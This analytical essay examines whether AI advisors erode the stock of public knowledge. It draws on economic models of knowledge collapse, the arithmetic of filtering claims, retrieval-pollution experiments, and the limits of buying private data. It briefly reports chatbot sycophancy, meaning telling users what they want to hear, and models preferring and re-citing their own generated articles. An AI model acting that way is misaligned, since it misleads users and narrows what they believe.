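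The number 4 comes from comparing the effort needed to maintain X with the effort people make. When X is tiny, halving it cuts the effort needed to a quarter. It also lowers the return on effort, but only by about 30%, because G(X) is then roughly proportional to the square root of X. If the elasticity is exactly 4, that drop cuts people's effort to a quarter too, which is just enough to maintain X. If the elasticity is higher, people make less effort than is needed, and X keeps shrinking.

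An elasticity above 4 is a strong assumption, because it implies that people would cut their effort by more than 93% if the reward halved.

With an elasticity this high and moderately accurate AI, the stock has a tipping point. In the example, any stock above about 0.009 recovers without AI, but with an AI precision of 0.3 it must start above about 0.2 to recover. Once the AI's precision passes roughly 0.34, the stock falls to zero wherever it starts. Just below that precision, people still succeed more than 40% of the time in the long run, so the change is abrupt.

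If the elasticity is below 4, there is no trap, because any positive stock recovers to a single long-run level. AI still lowers that level, and very accurate advice can leave people worse off. If the AI's precision increased without limit, the public stock and the long-run benefit to users would approach zero.

### More accurate advice and better pooling

Acemoglu and colleagues measure long-run welfare as the value of people's decisions minus the effort they put in. They prove that, under a mild condition on what people know at the start, this welfare has a single peak as AI precision rises. Beyond the peak, better advice makes people worse off. Extra accuracy adds little once the advice is already good, while each further loss of general knowledge hurts more because less is left. The peak can be at zero precision, in which case any AI lowers long-run welfare. In the worked example the peak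 is close to zero, and the best long-run success rate is barely higher than the rate without AI.

Better pooling has the opposite effect and always raises welfare. If more people share what they learn, each unit of effort adds more to the public stock, and the larger stock makes further effort more worthwhile. But pooling has to improve a great deal to make up for accurate advice. In the example with an AI precision of 1, it has to become about 14 times more effective to prevent collapse, and about 19 times more effective to bring long-run success back to 65%. If it became 100 times more effective, X would settle at about 4.7 and 82% of decisions would succeed. For very large communities, the paper proves that the AI precision a community can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of I, so each doubling of I raises it by the same small amount.

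AI might itself improve pooling, for instance by making scattered knowledge easier to find. Acemoglu and colleagues model this by letting the effective size of the pool grow exponentially with AI precision. The public stock still vanishes as the AI becomes extremely precise, unless the pool's effective size grows fast enough. With α = 1.2, it would have to grow about twelvefold for each additional unit of precision.

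The proposed remedy follows from the two ways AI can do harm. A regulator would first withhold personalised AI advice until the stock of public knowledge is safely above the tipping point, then permit it with enough random noise to keep its precision at the welfare-maximizing level. Companies and users seem very unlikely to accept this. A client would always prefer the more accurate advisor, and a company that degraded its product would lose customers to one that didn't.

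### One AI that everyone learns from

In that model, a larger pool always helps because people correctly combine everything they share. A companion paper, *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), drops this assumption. In its model, each person starts with one independent estimate of an unknown number, and nobody observes anything new afterwards. People then repeatedly average their estimates with those of the people they listen to, a process economists call the DeGroot model. Ideally, everyone would end up with the plain average of all the original estimates.

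People tend to listen to their own group, which gives the majority too much weight in the result. Suppose a majority is twice as large as a minority, and people are ten times as likely to be linked to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. The majority's original estimates should get 67% of the weight, but they get 78%.

The paper then adds an AI that collects everyone's current estimates, combines them using training weights and gives the result back to everyone. The faster the AI updates, the more closely it follows current opinion and the less it keeps of its earlier output. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that below a threshold updating speed, a range of training weights brings people closer to the ideal average across a wide range of segregation and for any pattern of reliance on the AI. Above that speed, practically no choice of weights does so, because the AI keeps collecting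 opinions it has already influenced and returns the distortion in them to people as if it were new evidence.

A fast AI doesn't always make things worse. Designers who knew a community's exact structure might find weights that helped. The proof also covers strongly segregated communities, in which people are many times more likely to listen to their own group. But developers rarely know who listens to whom, and millions of private advisors built on a few base models might behave much like the single AI in this paper.

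The same paper compares one general system with specialised ones, such as local newspapers, each drawing only on the group with first-hand knowledge of its subject. The specialised systems improve people's estimates on every subject. Replacing them with one general system makes estimates worse on at least one subject, because no single set of weights can favour the best-informed group on all of them. Much of this result comes from assuming that each specialised system draws on the right people and that those people rely on it most. A local newspaper without a reporter at the council, for example, would not meet these assumptions.

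### Whether scarcity brings people back

In the market that Grossman and Stiglitz described, a shortage of information corrects itself, because research pays better when prices reveal less. In knowledge collapse, a shortage of general knowledge gets worse, because people with less of it to draw on gain less from learning about their own case. Whether advisors gradually use up public knowledge or only reduce it to some lower level largely depends on which of these models is closer to the truth.

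*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) works out a self-correcting case. People either find out a fact for themselves, which takes effort, or ask a model, which takes almost none, and the next model trains on what they write. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and the effort of finding it out subtracts 0.3. People who find out for themselves are always right, so they end up with 0.7. Asking the model is better as long as it is right more than 70% of the time, so people switch to asking, and later models have fewer fresh facts to learn from. When accuracy drops below 70%, some people go back to finding out for themselves. Accuracy settles at 70%, and everyone ends up as well off as before the model existed. Anthropologists call this result Rogers' paradox, after a 1988 model of people who copy one another.

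Public knowledge survives in this model because someone always has a reason to find things out for themselves. If 5% of facts change between one AI model and the next, and copying is otherwise perfect, about 12% of the new training text must come from people who did so. People can also gain from the AI model if they differ in how hard it is for them to find things out. In one of Le's cases, this difficulty ranges from 0 to 0.6 and the AI model writes 30% of the text. The average person gets 0.84, compared with 0.70 without the AI model, and most of the gain goes to people for whom finding out is hard.

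Le also finds a stable way out of the paradox. If checking an answer lowers a user's payoff by only 0.05, and users look for themselves whenever the answer is wrong, the average payoff rises to about 0.93. The mother in Aldersby could check with a test strip, but users can easily check an answer about last week's council decision only if somebody has published the minutes. Le derived these results and confirmed them in simulations, but has not tested them on real users. In a related model from *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann and Akçay, 2026), people choose between working themselves, using AI and doing nothing. Whether AI helps or harms them depends on how much reason they had to do the work without it and on how badly models deteriorate when they train on their own output.

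A person deciding whether to look up a train time is like the people in Le's model, because the answer is more valuable the less they know. A patient's notes on her symptoms are closer to the context-specific knowledge described by Acemoglu and colleagues, since the notes are little use if nobody understands the disease. Most questions probably fall between these two cases.

### Disputed assumptions

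The most detailed critique is Kallel and El Louadi's *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026). They accept that people who learn for their own benefit contribute too little to public knowledge, and that AI could make this worse. The objection they consider most fundamental is that the model's two categories of knowledge never change, so it can account for the old knowledge that people lose but not for the new kinds of skill that may develop as people work with AI. They also object that collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which Acemoglu and colleagues never measure. They argue that doctors, lawyers and engineers don't abandon their training because a machine answers well, since they have licences, reputations and legal liability to think about.

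Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipate this in the original paper, where they note that professional standards, such as a minimum number of years of medical training, make effort less elastic. The MIT Stone Center's summary for general readers, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), adds that where learning is "sticky" in this way, AI erodes collective knowledge without eliminating it.

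But the elasticity also affects whether the erosion outweighs the benefit. If it is 2 instead of 5, and the pooling is adjusted so that X is still about 4 without AI, an AI with a precision of 1 reduces X to about 1.8, a large loss of public knowledge. Even so, 69% of decisions succeed in the long run, compared with 66% without AI, so users are better off with the same advisor that destroys public knowledge in the original example. Questions on Stack Overflow, a programming forum, fell after ChatGPT's release, which is consistent with a high elasticity, but some of those discussions may have moved out of public view.

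Kallel and El Louadi also ask what people do with the time AI saves them. They cite studies in which customer-support agents and professional writers worked faster with AI. If such workers use the extra time to solve harder problems and publish what they learn, public knowledge could grow. Acemoglu and colleagues don't fully answer this point. One of their extensions weakens the link between private effort and public contribution, and when the link is weak enough, the collapse trap disappears. But people in that extension still don't spend the saved time on other work that might add to public knowledge.

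Another objection is that the basic model doesn't allow AI to produce general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi point to AlphaFold, a system whose predictions of protein structures are available to biologists everywhere. The original paper relaxes this assumption in an extension on synthetic data, where machines add a fixed amount of general knowledge in every period. The stock of general knowledge then no longer has a steady state at zero and never disappears completely. More accurate personal advice still lowers the stock, because people make less effort.

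That reply assumes that the machines' contribution to public knowledge stays the same while their advice improves. Kallel and El Louadi let the two rise together, and in their simplified version the public stock can then grow as AI gets better. Acemoglu and colleagues expect machines to add most in areas such as games and formal proofs, where a computer can check the result, and much less where verification is slow or expensive. Checking a well for nitrate falls in the second group because it is expensive.

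Kallel and El Louadi also propose a test. In fields where people rely heavily on accurate AI, they expect the AI's recommendations to get worse eventually as the public knowledge behind them shrinks. Such a decline would be good evidence about private advisors, but it wouldn't test the original equations, in which the AI's precision is constant. To test those, researchers would have to measure whether people act less successfully on advice that is as accurate as before, and whether they contribute less in public once accurate advice is available.

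Hollis Robbins, a humanities scholar, objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model has no overlapping generations. Each person lives for one period and learns only for her own benefit, and nobody's main work is to preserve and pass on general knowledge. Robbins takes this missing role from evolutionary anthropology. Women past childbearing age make up roughly a third of adult women in the populations studied, and they put much of their effort into helping the young survive. Senior practitioners can do something similar for a profession, and better personal advice doesn't remove their reason for doing it.

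Robbins observes that such people would have the same mathematical effect as the machines in the synthetic-data extension, because their contribution doesn't fall to zero when everyone else stops learning. A few of them would make a large difference. If one person in ten in the worked example keeps up the old level of effort whatever the AI does, X settles at about 1.5 instead of zero, and the long-run success rate is 66%, slightly higher than before AI arrived.

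Many of the sources an advisor uses come from people whose job is to establish facts, such as the technician and the reporter in Aldersby. This weakens the claim that accurate advice leads to collapse, but the outcome then depends on whether those people can afford to continue. The technician will go on testing as long as the law requires it and the town pays. The reporter's salary depends on the readers that Gorchinskaya expects AI to take away, so she could lose her job even if her motives for doing it don't change. In his *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, the economist Thiemo Fetzer argues more generally that markets reward personalised prediction because companies can sell it, and pay too little for checking, replication and public reasoning.

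## The case that a good filter is enough

Fetzer complains that markets pay too little for checking. People who trust filters reply that language models have made checking so cheap that an advisor can check every claim as thoroughly as a careful reader checks a few.

They can also point out that readers have coped with a lot of bad text before. According to The Argument's *Are you there Grok?*, Western Europe produced 2.7 million books in the 1300s, when scribes copied each one by hand, and 217 million in the century after 1500, when it had the printing press. Many of the new books were quackery or propaganda, yet someone who chose well could learn far more than earlier readers could. AI has again made bad text easier to produce, but a page that an advisor discards doesn't harm the user. Nonsense about tap water online won't harm the mother in Aldersby as long as her advisor finds the council's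 minutes and ignores the rest.

The political science preprint *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that fears about AI's effect on what people see and believe are probably overstated, because most people will continue to read little political news and it is hard to change opinions lastingly. This is a reason to doubt that more false text automatically leads to more false belief, though it isn't evidence about how accurate an AI advisor is.

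### Cheap checking

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes several tools that near-term AI could make practical. One, reliability tracking, would collect a person's past public statements and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would then score whether the factual claims agreed with primary sources, whether the predictions came true and whether the person kept the promises on time. An advisor with such a record might trust a minister's budget figures but discount his estimate of when a bridge will open.

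Another tool, provenance tracing, would break a document into single claims and follow each one through its citations to the original data. It would score every link and look for sources that cite each other in a circle. In Aldersby, it might find that an encyclopedia article and three blogs all got the nitrate figure from one newspaper story, which got it from the laboratory. The advisor would then count one measurement instead of five agreeing sources.

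The cost depends on how thoroughly the system checks. Forethought estimates that assessing one person's track record would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars. A tool that flagged misleading rhetoric in everything someone read would cost at least a dollar per hour of reading at late-2025 prices, and perhaps tens or hundreds. Most people would not pay that, though it would be a trivial expense for a pension fund.

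Forethought worries more about whether people would use and trust a public rating system, and whether those with bad ratings would sue. A private advisor avoids most of these problems because only its client sees the ratings and has to trust them.

A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter argues that finding out what is true is mostly a matter of tracing claims and weighing the evidence for them, because people get nearly all their information second-hand. The reader, who links to Oliver Sourbut's essay "A full epistemic stack", expects AI to help more by "hugely expanding the availability of clerical checking, tracing, and knowledge mapping work" than by having more insight.

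The same comment admits that noise and convincing fakes make tracing harder. They cause harm even when nobody believes them, because people correctly notice that they can't tell what is true and stop trying. An advisor would not give up in this way, but it would be unable to trace the same claims.

### Chatbots and expert opinion

Other supporters point to the chatbots that people already use. The philosopher Dan Williams, quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026), calls language models "a technocratising force" that shifts influence back towards experts after years in which social media took it away. Burn-Murdoch tested this idea in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (Financial Times, March 2026). Using tens of thousands of answers to questions about policy and political beliefs, he found that all the widely used chatbots nudged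 people away from extreme positions, though in somewhat different ways.

Matthews gives an example in *Pro-social media*. After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, X users asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, whether she had been trying to run the agent over. Grok said she had not, which many people in the discussion did not want to hear. According to Matthews, the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave similar answers.

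Not everyone accepts the general claim. UnHerd (2026) calls Burn-Murdoch's analysis "at best, questionable" as social science, and Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, expect chatbots to divide people further. Matthews himself suspects that sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, becomes dangerous mainly when the model has a lot of context about one user. Most people who ask a chatbot a quick question give it little context, but a private advisor would have years of its client's messages.

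The agreement among chatbots is also weaker evidence than it looks. Matthews attributes it to developers training their models on very similar collections of text, so four chatbots that agree are not four independent sources. They can also share a slant. The Oxford Internet Institute reports that when people asked several models to edit social media posts on contested subjects, the models shifted the posts in similar directions, for instance towards gun control and against the death penalty, even when instructed to preserve the meaning. Editing is a different task from filtering, but the result suggests that a model used to check another may share its slant.

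Williams compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed more than a century ago. According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, the bureaus would assemble facts by scientific methods and explain them to citizens and officials. Chatbots have taken on the explaining. In the Minneapolis case, Grok could contradict its users because there were pictures and witness accounts of the shooting.

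### The arithmetic of filtering

Suppose that a share q of the claims that reach an advisor are true. The filter keeps a share s of the true claims and, by mistake, a share f of the false ones. The purity of what it keeps, meaning the share that is true, is

purity = qs / (qs + (1 − q)f)

Take a filter that keeps 95% of true claims and 5% of false ones, so that s = 0.95 and f = 0.05. This is what it does with 1,000 claims:

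| Share of claims that are true (q) | True claims kept | False claims kept | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 855 | 5 | 99.4% |
| 50% | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 10% | 95 | 45 | 68% |

The middle row supports the case for filters. Half of what the advisor reads is false, but 19 out of every 20 claims it keeps are true. In the bottom row, about a third of the claims the same filter keeps are false.

To get back to a purity of 99.4% when only one claim in ten is true, the filter would have to let through one false claim in 1,620 instead of one in 20, while still keeping 95% of the true ones. That is 81 times fewer false claims, because the odds that a claim is true are 9:1 at q = 0.9 and 1:9 at q = 0.1, and the filter has to offset that 81-fold drop.

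Making the filter stricter could do this, but it would also reject many true claims. If the filter gives each claim a score, and the scores of true and false claims form two bell curves of equal width, raising the pass mark enough to reach 99.4% would reject about 56% of the true claims. The losses would probably be greatest among claims with little support elsewhere, such as a story that only the Aldersby weekly has printed.

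Checking each claim again by a different method works much better. If a second check has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, purity at q = 0.1 rises from 68% to 98%. A third check raises it to 99.9%, although the three together discard 14% of the true claims. An advisor with money to spend could run many such checks, which makes this a strong argument for filters. But the argument fails if the checks make the same mistakes. If one false claim in 100 is convincing enough to pass every check, purity at q = 0.1 cannot exceed about 92%, however many checks the advisor adds.

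An advisor also has some control over q, because it chooses where to look. If it goes to the websites of the council and the laboratory, nine in ten of the claims it finds may be true even when most of the web is rubbish. A sensible advisor would do this whenever it could, so the amount of rubbish matters less than pessimists tend to assume. The method depends on those sites staying accurate and open, and it is harder to use where no obvious authority exists.

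If none of the claims is true, q is zero, and so is the purity of anything the filter keeps. Even a perfect filter therefore cannot make up for a source that nobody has tested.

The formula also treats every claim as either true or false, but an advisor needs information that is relevant as well as true. Most of the errors that Suzgun and colleagues found came from searches that missed the right page. A filter that removed every false sentence from the web would not fix those errors, because a search could still return an accurate page about the next town's well.

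A true claim can mislead even when it is about the right subject. The philosophy paper *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* uses the phrase "killer vaccine" as an example. The European Medicines Agency has recorded about one reported death per 100,000 doses of Covid-19 vaccine, and some of those people would have died anyway. A page could list such deaths accurately and still leave a reader far too frightened of the vaccine.

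### Detectors and labels

One possible shortcut is to discard all machine-written text, of which there is a lot. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that about 9% of newly published US news articles are partly or fully AI-generated. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) cite their own earlier finding that people now publish as many AI-generated articles online as human-written ones. The two figures cover different kinds of site, and news publishers presumably have more reason to be careful than the average website.

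Detectors miss a good deal of machine-written text, including about three articles in ten in the trial by Allaham and Diakopoulos. If half the pages in a collection are machine-written, and a detector with this miss rate never flags a human page by mistake, 23% of the pages left after filtering are still machine-written. Real detectors also flag some human writing, and a page lost that way might be the only record of something.

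The alternative to catching every fake record is to prove where genuine ones come from. A laboratory can add a digital signature to a report, a code that only the laboratory can produce and that no longer matches if anyone changes a word. This would work against the propaganda sites that copied real news articles and altered a paragraph, if the original publisher had signed the article. Marchal and colleagues also call for technical systems that track where information came from.

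Such labels are not much use until most honest publishers adopt them. Suppose half of all records are genuine, no fake has a valid signature, and only one genuine record in ten has one. A record without a signature still has a 47% chance of being genuine, so the advisor learns almost nothing from the missing signature. If 95% of genuine records had signatures, that chance would fall to about 5%, and the advisor could safely ignore most unsigned records. Small councils and volunteer projects would probably be among the last to sign their pages, and they hold many of the records that have no substitute.

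A signature also shows only who issued a record and that nobody has altered it since. If the technician in Aldersby misread her instrument, the advisor would receive the wrong number with a valid signature.

### Experiments with polluted collections

The best evidence on whether filters work comes from experiments that mix machine-written pages into a search collection. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) took 1,000 questions with human-checked answers from a standard test set and collected ten pages for each from Google. They then added machine-written pages until these made up two thirds of the collection. At each stage, a ranking program picked the ten best pages for each question, and a small version of GPT-5 wrote an answer from them.

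The experiment used two kinds of added page. The rewrites were polished articles that a model had put together from the original pages, and the misleading pages contained plausible errors in names and numbers. The experiment also compared BM25, a long-established formula that ranks pages by matching keywords, with a small language model that ranked them by meaning.

| Added pages | Ranker | Machine-written share of top ten | Machine-written share of citations | Answers correct, before and after |
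|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites | keywords | 81% | 87% | 68.2% → 67.7% |
| Rewrites | language model | 80% | 82% | 68.4% → 70.2% |
| Misleading | keywords | 19% | 0.5% | 68.2% → 65.6% |
| Misleading | language model | 0.1% | 0% | 68.4% → 67.9% |

The last row is a strong result for the filter. The collection held 20,000 misleading pages, and about nine of them, roughly one in 2,200, reached the language model's top-ten lists. That is better than the formula's threshold of one in 1,620 for when nine claims in ten were false. The keyword ranker let in about one in 11, but the model that wrote the answers cited almost none of those pages, so it acted as a second filter.

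Yu and colleagues emphasise that accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6% with the keyword ranker. The drop may be real, but it is small enough to be partly chance. Accuracy still varied between 66.6% and 69.0% across stages with the language-model ranker, which kept out almost every misleading page.

The error rate probably won't be this low everywhere. The test questions were general, and the ranker's training may often have covered the answer, which makes a false page easy to recognise. Training would not help it check last week's nitrate reading. The collection also contained exactly ten original pages for each question, so a ranker could get a perfect top ten by detecting any difference between the original and added pages, even if it couldn't tell which were true. Propagandists will probably also put more effort into their pages than went into the added ones, which a program rewrote automatically.

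A larger model judged 67% of the machine-written rewrites correct, compared with 52% of the original web pages, probably because each rewrite combined several originals. An advisor that discarded all machine-written text would therefore have lost the more accurate part of its material. Supporters of filters can fairly take this as evidence that a polluted web is still usable.

But the rewrites got their facts from the original pages, which stayed in the collection throughout. The experiment shows what happens when people add machine-written text to an ample supply of sources, but not what happens when that supply shrinks. Yu and colleagues call the result "deceptively healthy" because accuracy stays level while rewrites come to make up about four fifths of the pages behind the answers. They note that watermarks, hidden patterns that identify a model's text, work on individual documents and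 don't address how a large number of such documents affects search results.

Druck and Smith found that a filter may be biased towards its own work. They asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic questions that have no single right answer, and let them retrieve articles they had written from their earlier answers, alongside or instead of the original pages. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. This did not happen in control runs without self-written articles.

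One question was which streamers on Twitch, a video platform, are the best. At first, ten answers from the same model named different people. After five rounds, each streamer appeared either in all ten answers or in none. One who had started in half of the answers was now in all of them, and another who had appeared often was now in none. When Druck and Smith repeated the simulation, different streamers survived, so the final list depended a good deal on chance.

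The models cited their own articles more often than other pages, even after Druck and Smith accounted for quality. Some collapse is built into the design because nobody publishes anything new during a simulation. Druck and Smith also work for a company that studies how brands appear in AI answers. They left out factual questions, where every answer ought to be the same, so their result is about the variety of answers, not their accuracy. A loss of variety would still matter to a client choosing a school or a fund manager. She would see a consensus where there had been a range of reasonable opinions, and asking her advisor again would only reinforce that impression.

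The same preference could affect facts. If a model has learned something false, the articles it writes will contain the error, and it will rate them as accurate when it reads them later. Checks by the same model would then share the mistake, and shared mistakes limit purity. Using models from several companies would help, but less than if the models had learned from different text.

### How to tell whether a filter works

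These calculations assume that somebody knows s and f. To measure them, a developer has to run the filter on claims already known to be true or false, and the better the filter is supposed to be, the more of these claims the developer needs. If the filter rejects every known falsehood in the test, the developer needs 59 of them to show with 95% confidence that it accepts fewer than one false claim in 20, and about 4,850 to show that it accepts fewer than one in 1,620.

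Somebody has to establish that those claims are false. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* describes a vicious circle in this task. To know that a claim is misinformation, developers need a reliable method of identifying misinformation, but they can't know that the method is reliable unless they know which claims are misinformation. A water test avoids this circle because it doesn't depend on what anyone has written about the well.

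Developers could use expert consensus as the standard instead. The paper objects that experts sometimes agree for practical reasons while still having doubts, and that a consensus can change. Some scientific findings, however, are so secure that nobody expects them to change. The philosopher Peter Vickers lists 30, including that the Sun is a star and that DNA has the structure of a double helix. But questions with such secure answers are mostly easy, so a filter could get all 30 right and still be poor at judging a new drug or a disputed budget.

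That argument goes too far if it implies that nobody can calibrate a filter without settling every dispute first. Many claims can be checked against later events. If a pension fund's advisor says in March that a factory is running, the fund will usually find out by the end of the year whether that was true, and it can track how often the advisor is right. For controversial areas, Forethought suggests letting users name the sources they trust or marking claims as disputed, which is more modest but workable.

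But results from one subject may not carry over to another. A filter with an excellent record on company accounts could do badly on local councils, and the only way to find out is to compare its judgements with what the councils did. When a town loses its reporter and its council stops publishing minutes, the advisor loses its record of the town, and its developer can no longer check what it says about the place. The error rate there could rise a long way before anyone had the evidence to measure it.

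## The case that money can secure the supply

When a council stops publishing its minutes, an advisor loses its record of the town, but a client who badly needs to know something can still pay a person to find out. The mother in Aldersby could send a bottle of tap water to a laboratory. A pension fund could hire an engineer to count the lorries leaving a factory. On this view, the decline of public sources harms only people who can't afford private ones.

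In a more hopeful version of this argument, users with small budgets benefit too. Companies that sell AI advisors need good sources as much as their customers do, and the largest have far more money than any newspaper. They should therefore be willing to pay to keep those sources going.

### Buying facts directly

Rich people bought private news before there was a public press. In the late sixteenth century the Fuggers, an Augsburg banking family, collected thousands of handwritten newsletters about wars, trade and court politics from cities across Europe. Johann Carolus of Strasbourg sold the same kind of news in handwritten copies to a few wealthy subscribers before 1605, when he began printing what many historians call the first newspaper.

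Investors still buy information. A Bloomberg terminal, which combines market prices, company records and the work of a large newsroom, costs roughly $30,000 a year per user. Firms called expert networks arrange paid calls with specialists, such as a former plant manager who can explain why a factory is running late. An AI advisor could make such research cheaper by drafting hundreds of requests for official records or finding the right person to call.

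Private research can even become more attractive when public information is scarce. The pension fund would have more reason to send its engineer if the business press had closed, as in the market that Grossman and Stiglitz described.

Anyone who commissions reporting has to begin with a question, but much of the value of reporting lies in answers to questions that nobody thought to ask. Residents of Bell, a poor suburb of Los Angeles, wondered for years how their officials could live so well. The town's newspaper had closed in the late 1990s. In 2010, reporters from the *Los Angeles Times* found that the town manager was earning $787,637 a year, up from $72,000 in 1993. Anyone could have hired an investigator to ask for his contract before then, probably for a few hundred dollars, but only someone who already suspected the answer would have known it was worth the money.

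### What lenders did when newspapers closed

US towns and counties borrow for schools and water systems by selling municipal bonds, so the people who lend to them have a direct interest in how they are run. Investors who expect waste or default demand a higher yield, the return they earn on the bond. Gao, Lee and Murphy (2020) used this in *Financing dies in darkness?* to test whether anyone replaces a lost newspaper.

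The researchers identified 204 counties that lost a daily newspaper between 1996 and 2015, also counting as lost any paper that cut back to fewer than four days a week. They left out counties that had more than three papers before the closure. They compared bond yields before the closure with yields from three years after it onward, because this market reacts slowly. Yields on new bonds rose by 5.5 basis points, or 0.055 percentage points. Yields on revenue bonds, which a town repays from the income of a particular project, rose by 10.6 basis points. On an average issue of $65 million, ten extra basis points cost about $650,000 over ten years.

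A declining local economy could cause both a newspaper's closure and a higher yield, so Gao and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation. They matched each county with a neighbour of similar population that had its own newspaper, and found that yields rose by 7.3 basis points more in the county with the closure. A closure raised yields by 10.3 basis points in counties with few newspapers but had no significant effect in counties with many. They also used the spread of Craigslist, a classified advertising website that reached different areas at different times and took revenue from local papers. Closures brought on by Craigslist raised yields by four to six basis points.

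Online sources didn't seem to fill the gap, since the effect was about the same in states with high and low internet use. But the data end in 2015, before language models could read council documents for anyone.

Lenders plainly did not replace everything the newspaper had provided, but it is less clear how much of the higher yield reflects their ignorance, because local government also got worse. After a closure, government wages rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of all wages in the county, taxes rose by about $85 per resident and the county deficit by about $53. A perfectly informed lender would also charge such a borrower more. The prices at which investors traded the bonds also became about 5% more dispersed, which is better evidence of missing information because it suggests that investors found it harder to agree on what the bonds were worth.

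The bonds also trade largely among local investors, who may lack the research budget of a big fund. Banks and other corporate lenders presumably have that budget, but a 2025 study found that they charged companies roughly 30 basis points more, and imposed stricter conditions, in areas that had lost their newspapers. *Local News Shortage Leads to $1.1 Billion in Extra Borrowing Costs* cites the study in a report for Rebuild Local News, a group that campaigns for local journalism.

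Lenders had little reason to hire a replacement reporter. Ten basis points on $65 million is $65,000 a year, slightly more than the $60,000 that Rebuild Local News gives as a reporter's median salary. One good reporter might therefore save enough on a single bond issue to cover her salary. But an investor who holds $1 million of those bonds has only $1,000 a year at stake, and the higher yield, which taxpayers fund, already compensates him for the risk.

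A private report would not have had the same effect as a published one. A lender who learned privately that the council was overpaying its staff could avoid the council's bonds, but the overpayment would continue.

### Private numbers and the official count

The people who trade on US employment figures can afford almost any information that is for sale. Several companies sell or publish their own estimates. The best known is ADP, which processes pay for more than 26 million workers, about a fifth of the private workforce, and reports monthly how many jobs employers have added or cut.

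Once a year, according to ADP Research, ADP aligns its estimates with the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages, a government count based on the tax records businesses must file under state unemployment insurance laws. The census covers over 95% of US employment, but the public gets it only after five months. ADP's estimates come out sooner, and ADP can use the census to check whether its sample still resembles the country.

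The census matters because ADP's records cover only the companies that use ADP. If those companies started to grow faster than others, the records would show rapid growth, but we couldn't tell from them that it was unusual. A larger sample doesn't necessarily help. Revelio Labs, another supplier, uses more than 100 million online professional profiles, which cover about two thirds of people in work. The official monthly survey covers only about 27%, according to the Richmond Fed's *Public and Private Labor Market Data* (2026), but statisticians choose its sample to represent the whole economy.

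The people who run the survey divide employers in each state into 104 groups by industry and size, then pick at random within each group. If a group has 100 employers and the survey reaches two of them, each counts for 50. This requires a list of nearly every employer in the country, which exists because the law requires employers to register. A private company could buy millions more payroll records and still not have such a list.

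Private sources also miss people who leave no record in them. The Richmond Fed paper uses data from a job-search website with over 130 million applications, but even those data don't show whether a person who stopped applying had given up or moved to another site. Companies that see payrolls or job searches struggle to measure unemployment for similar reasons.

The Richmond Fed's *Monthly Job Reports* compares the private estimates of monthly job changes with the official ones for 2022 to 2025:

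| | ADP | Revelio |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with official figure | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Months with the right direction (gain or loss) | 90% | 90% |
| Months within 50% of official figure | 65% | 46% |
| Months within 25% | 46% | 23% |
| Months within 10% | 17% | 4% |

Both follow the trend well but are unreliable about the size of the change in any one month. They are least accurate in unusual times, when a client most wants to know what is happening. In April 2020, as the pandemic shut businesses, the official figure was a loss of 19.6 million jobs, while ADP estimated a loss of 6.1 million.

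### The gap of autumn 2025

The US government shut down for 43 days from 1 October 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the official figures on jobs and prices, stopped almost all its releases. The asset manager Apollo soon published a 75-page collection of private data. It suggested following restaurant reservations, hotel occupancy and attendance at Broadway shows (Axios, *How to measure the economy when the government isn't doing it*, 2025). During the 2013 shutdown, the investment firm Carlyle published indicators from the more than 200 companies it owned (Primack, *No government data?*, 2013).

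The suppliers soon contradicted each other. For September, ADP estimated a loss of 32,000 jobs and Revelio a gain of 60,000. Economists had forecast a gain of 50,000 (Wiseman, 2025, *Economy adds 119,000 jobs in September*). The official report, released seven weeks late, showed a gain of 119,000. The definitions differ somewhat, since ADP counts only private employers, but before that report an investor with all of the other estimates could not have told whether employment was growing or shrinking.

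Three months later, the bureau checked its monthly estimates against state records and cut its figure for job growth in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, or from about 49,000 a month to 15,000, as NACS's *Job Growth Was Overstated in 2025, but 2026 Has Strong Start* (2026) reported. The revision made ADP's bleak figures look more reasonable. According to Reuters' *Blend of private and official data would better guide the Fed* (2026), a group of economists concluded that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, would probably have cut interest rates sooner if it had combined private and official data.

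This is good evidence for buying private data, because the data gave clients an early warning that the first official reports missed. But investors needed another official source, the state records, to show that the warning was right. Without those records, they would still be arguing about whether ADP or the bureau had the better sample.

Prices were a different problem, because the bureau could not collect most October prices once the month had passed. For some categories it carried earlier prices forward, as if they had not changed, and in December it reported annual inflation of 2.7% when economists had expected 3.1%. "This is a wacky number," Diane Swonk, chief economist at the accounting firm KPMG, told Fortune (2025). The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland runs a model that estimates current inflation and needs past monthly rates as inputs. The bank's *Inflation Nowcasting Model Methodological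 Approach* (2025) indicates that it filled the October gap with the model's own estimate.

Some private companies recorded prices throughout the shutdown, and slides from the San Francisco Fed list one of them, PriceStats, among the sources policymakers used during it. A client could therefore buy some October prices in November, but only because somebody had already been collecting them. No payment could have recovered prices that nobody had collected, and the same is true of a council meeting that no one attended or a well that no one tested last year.

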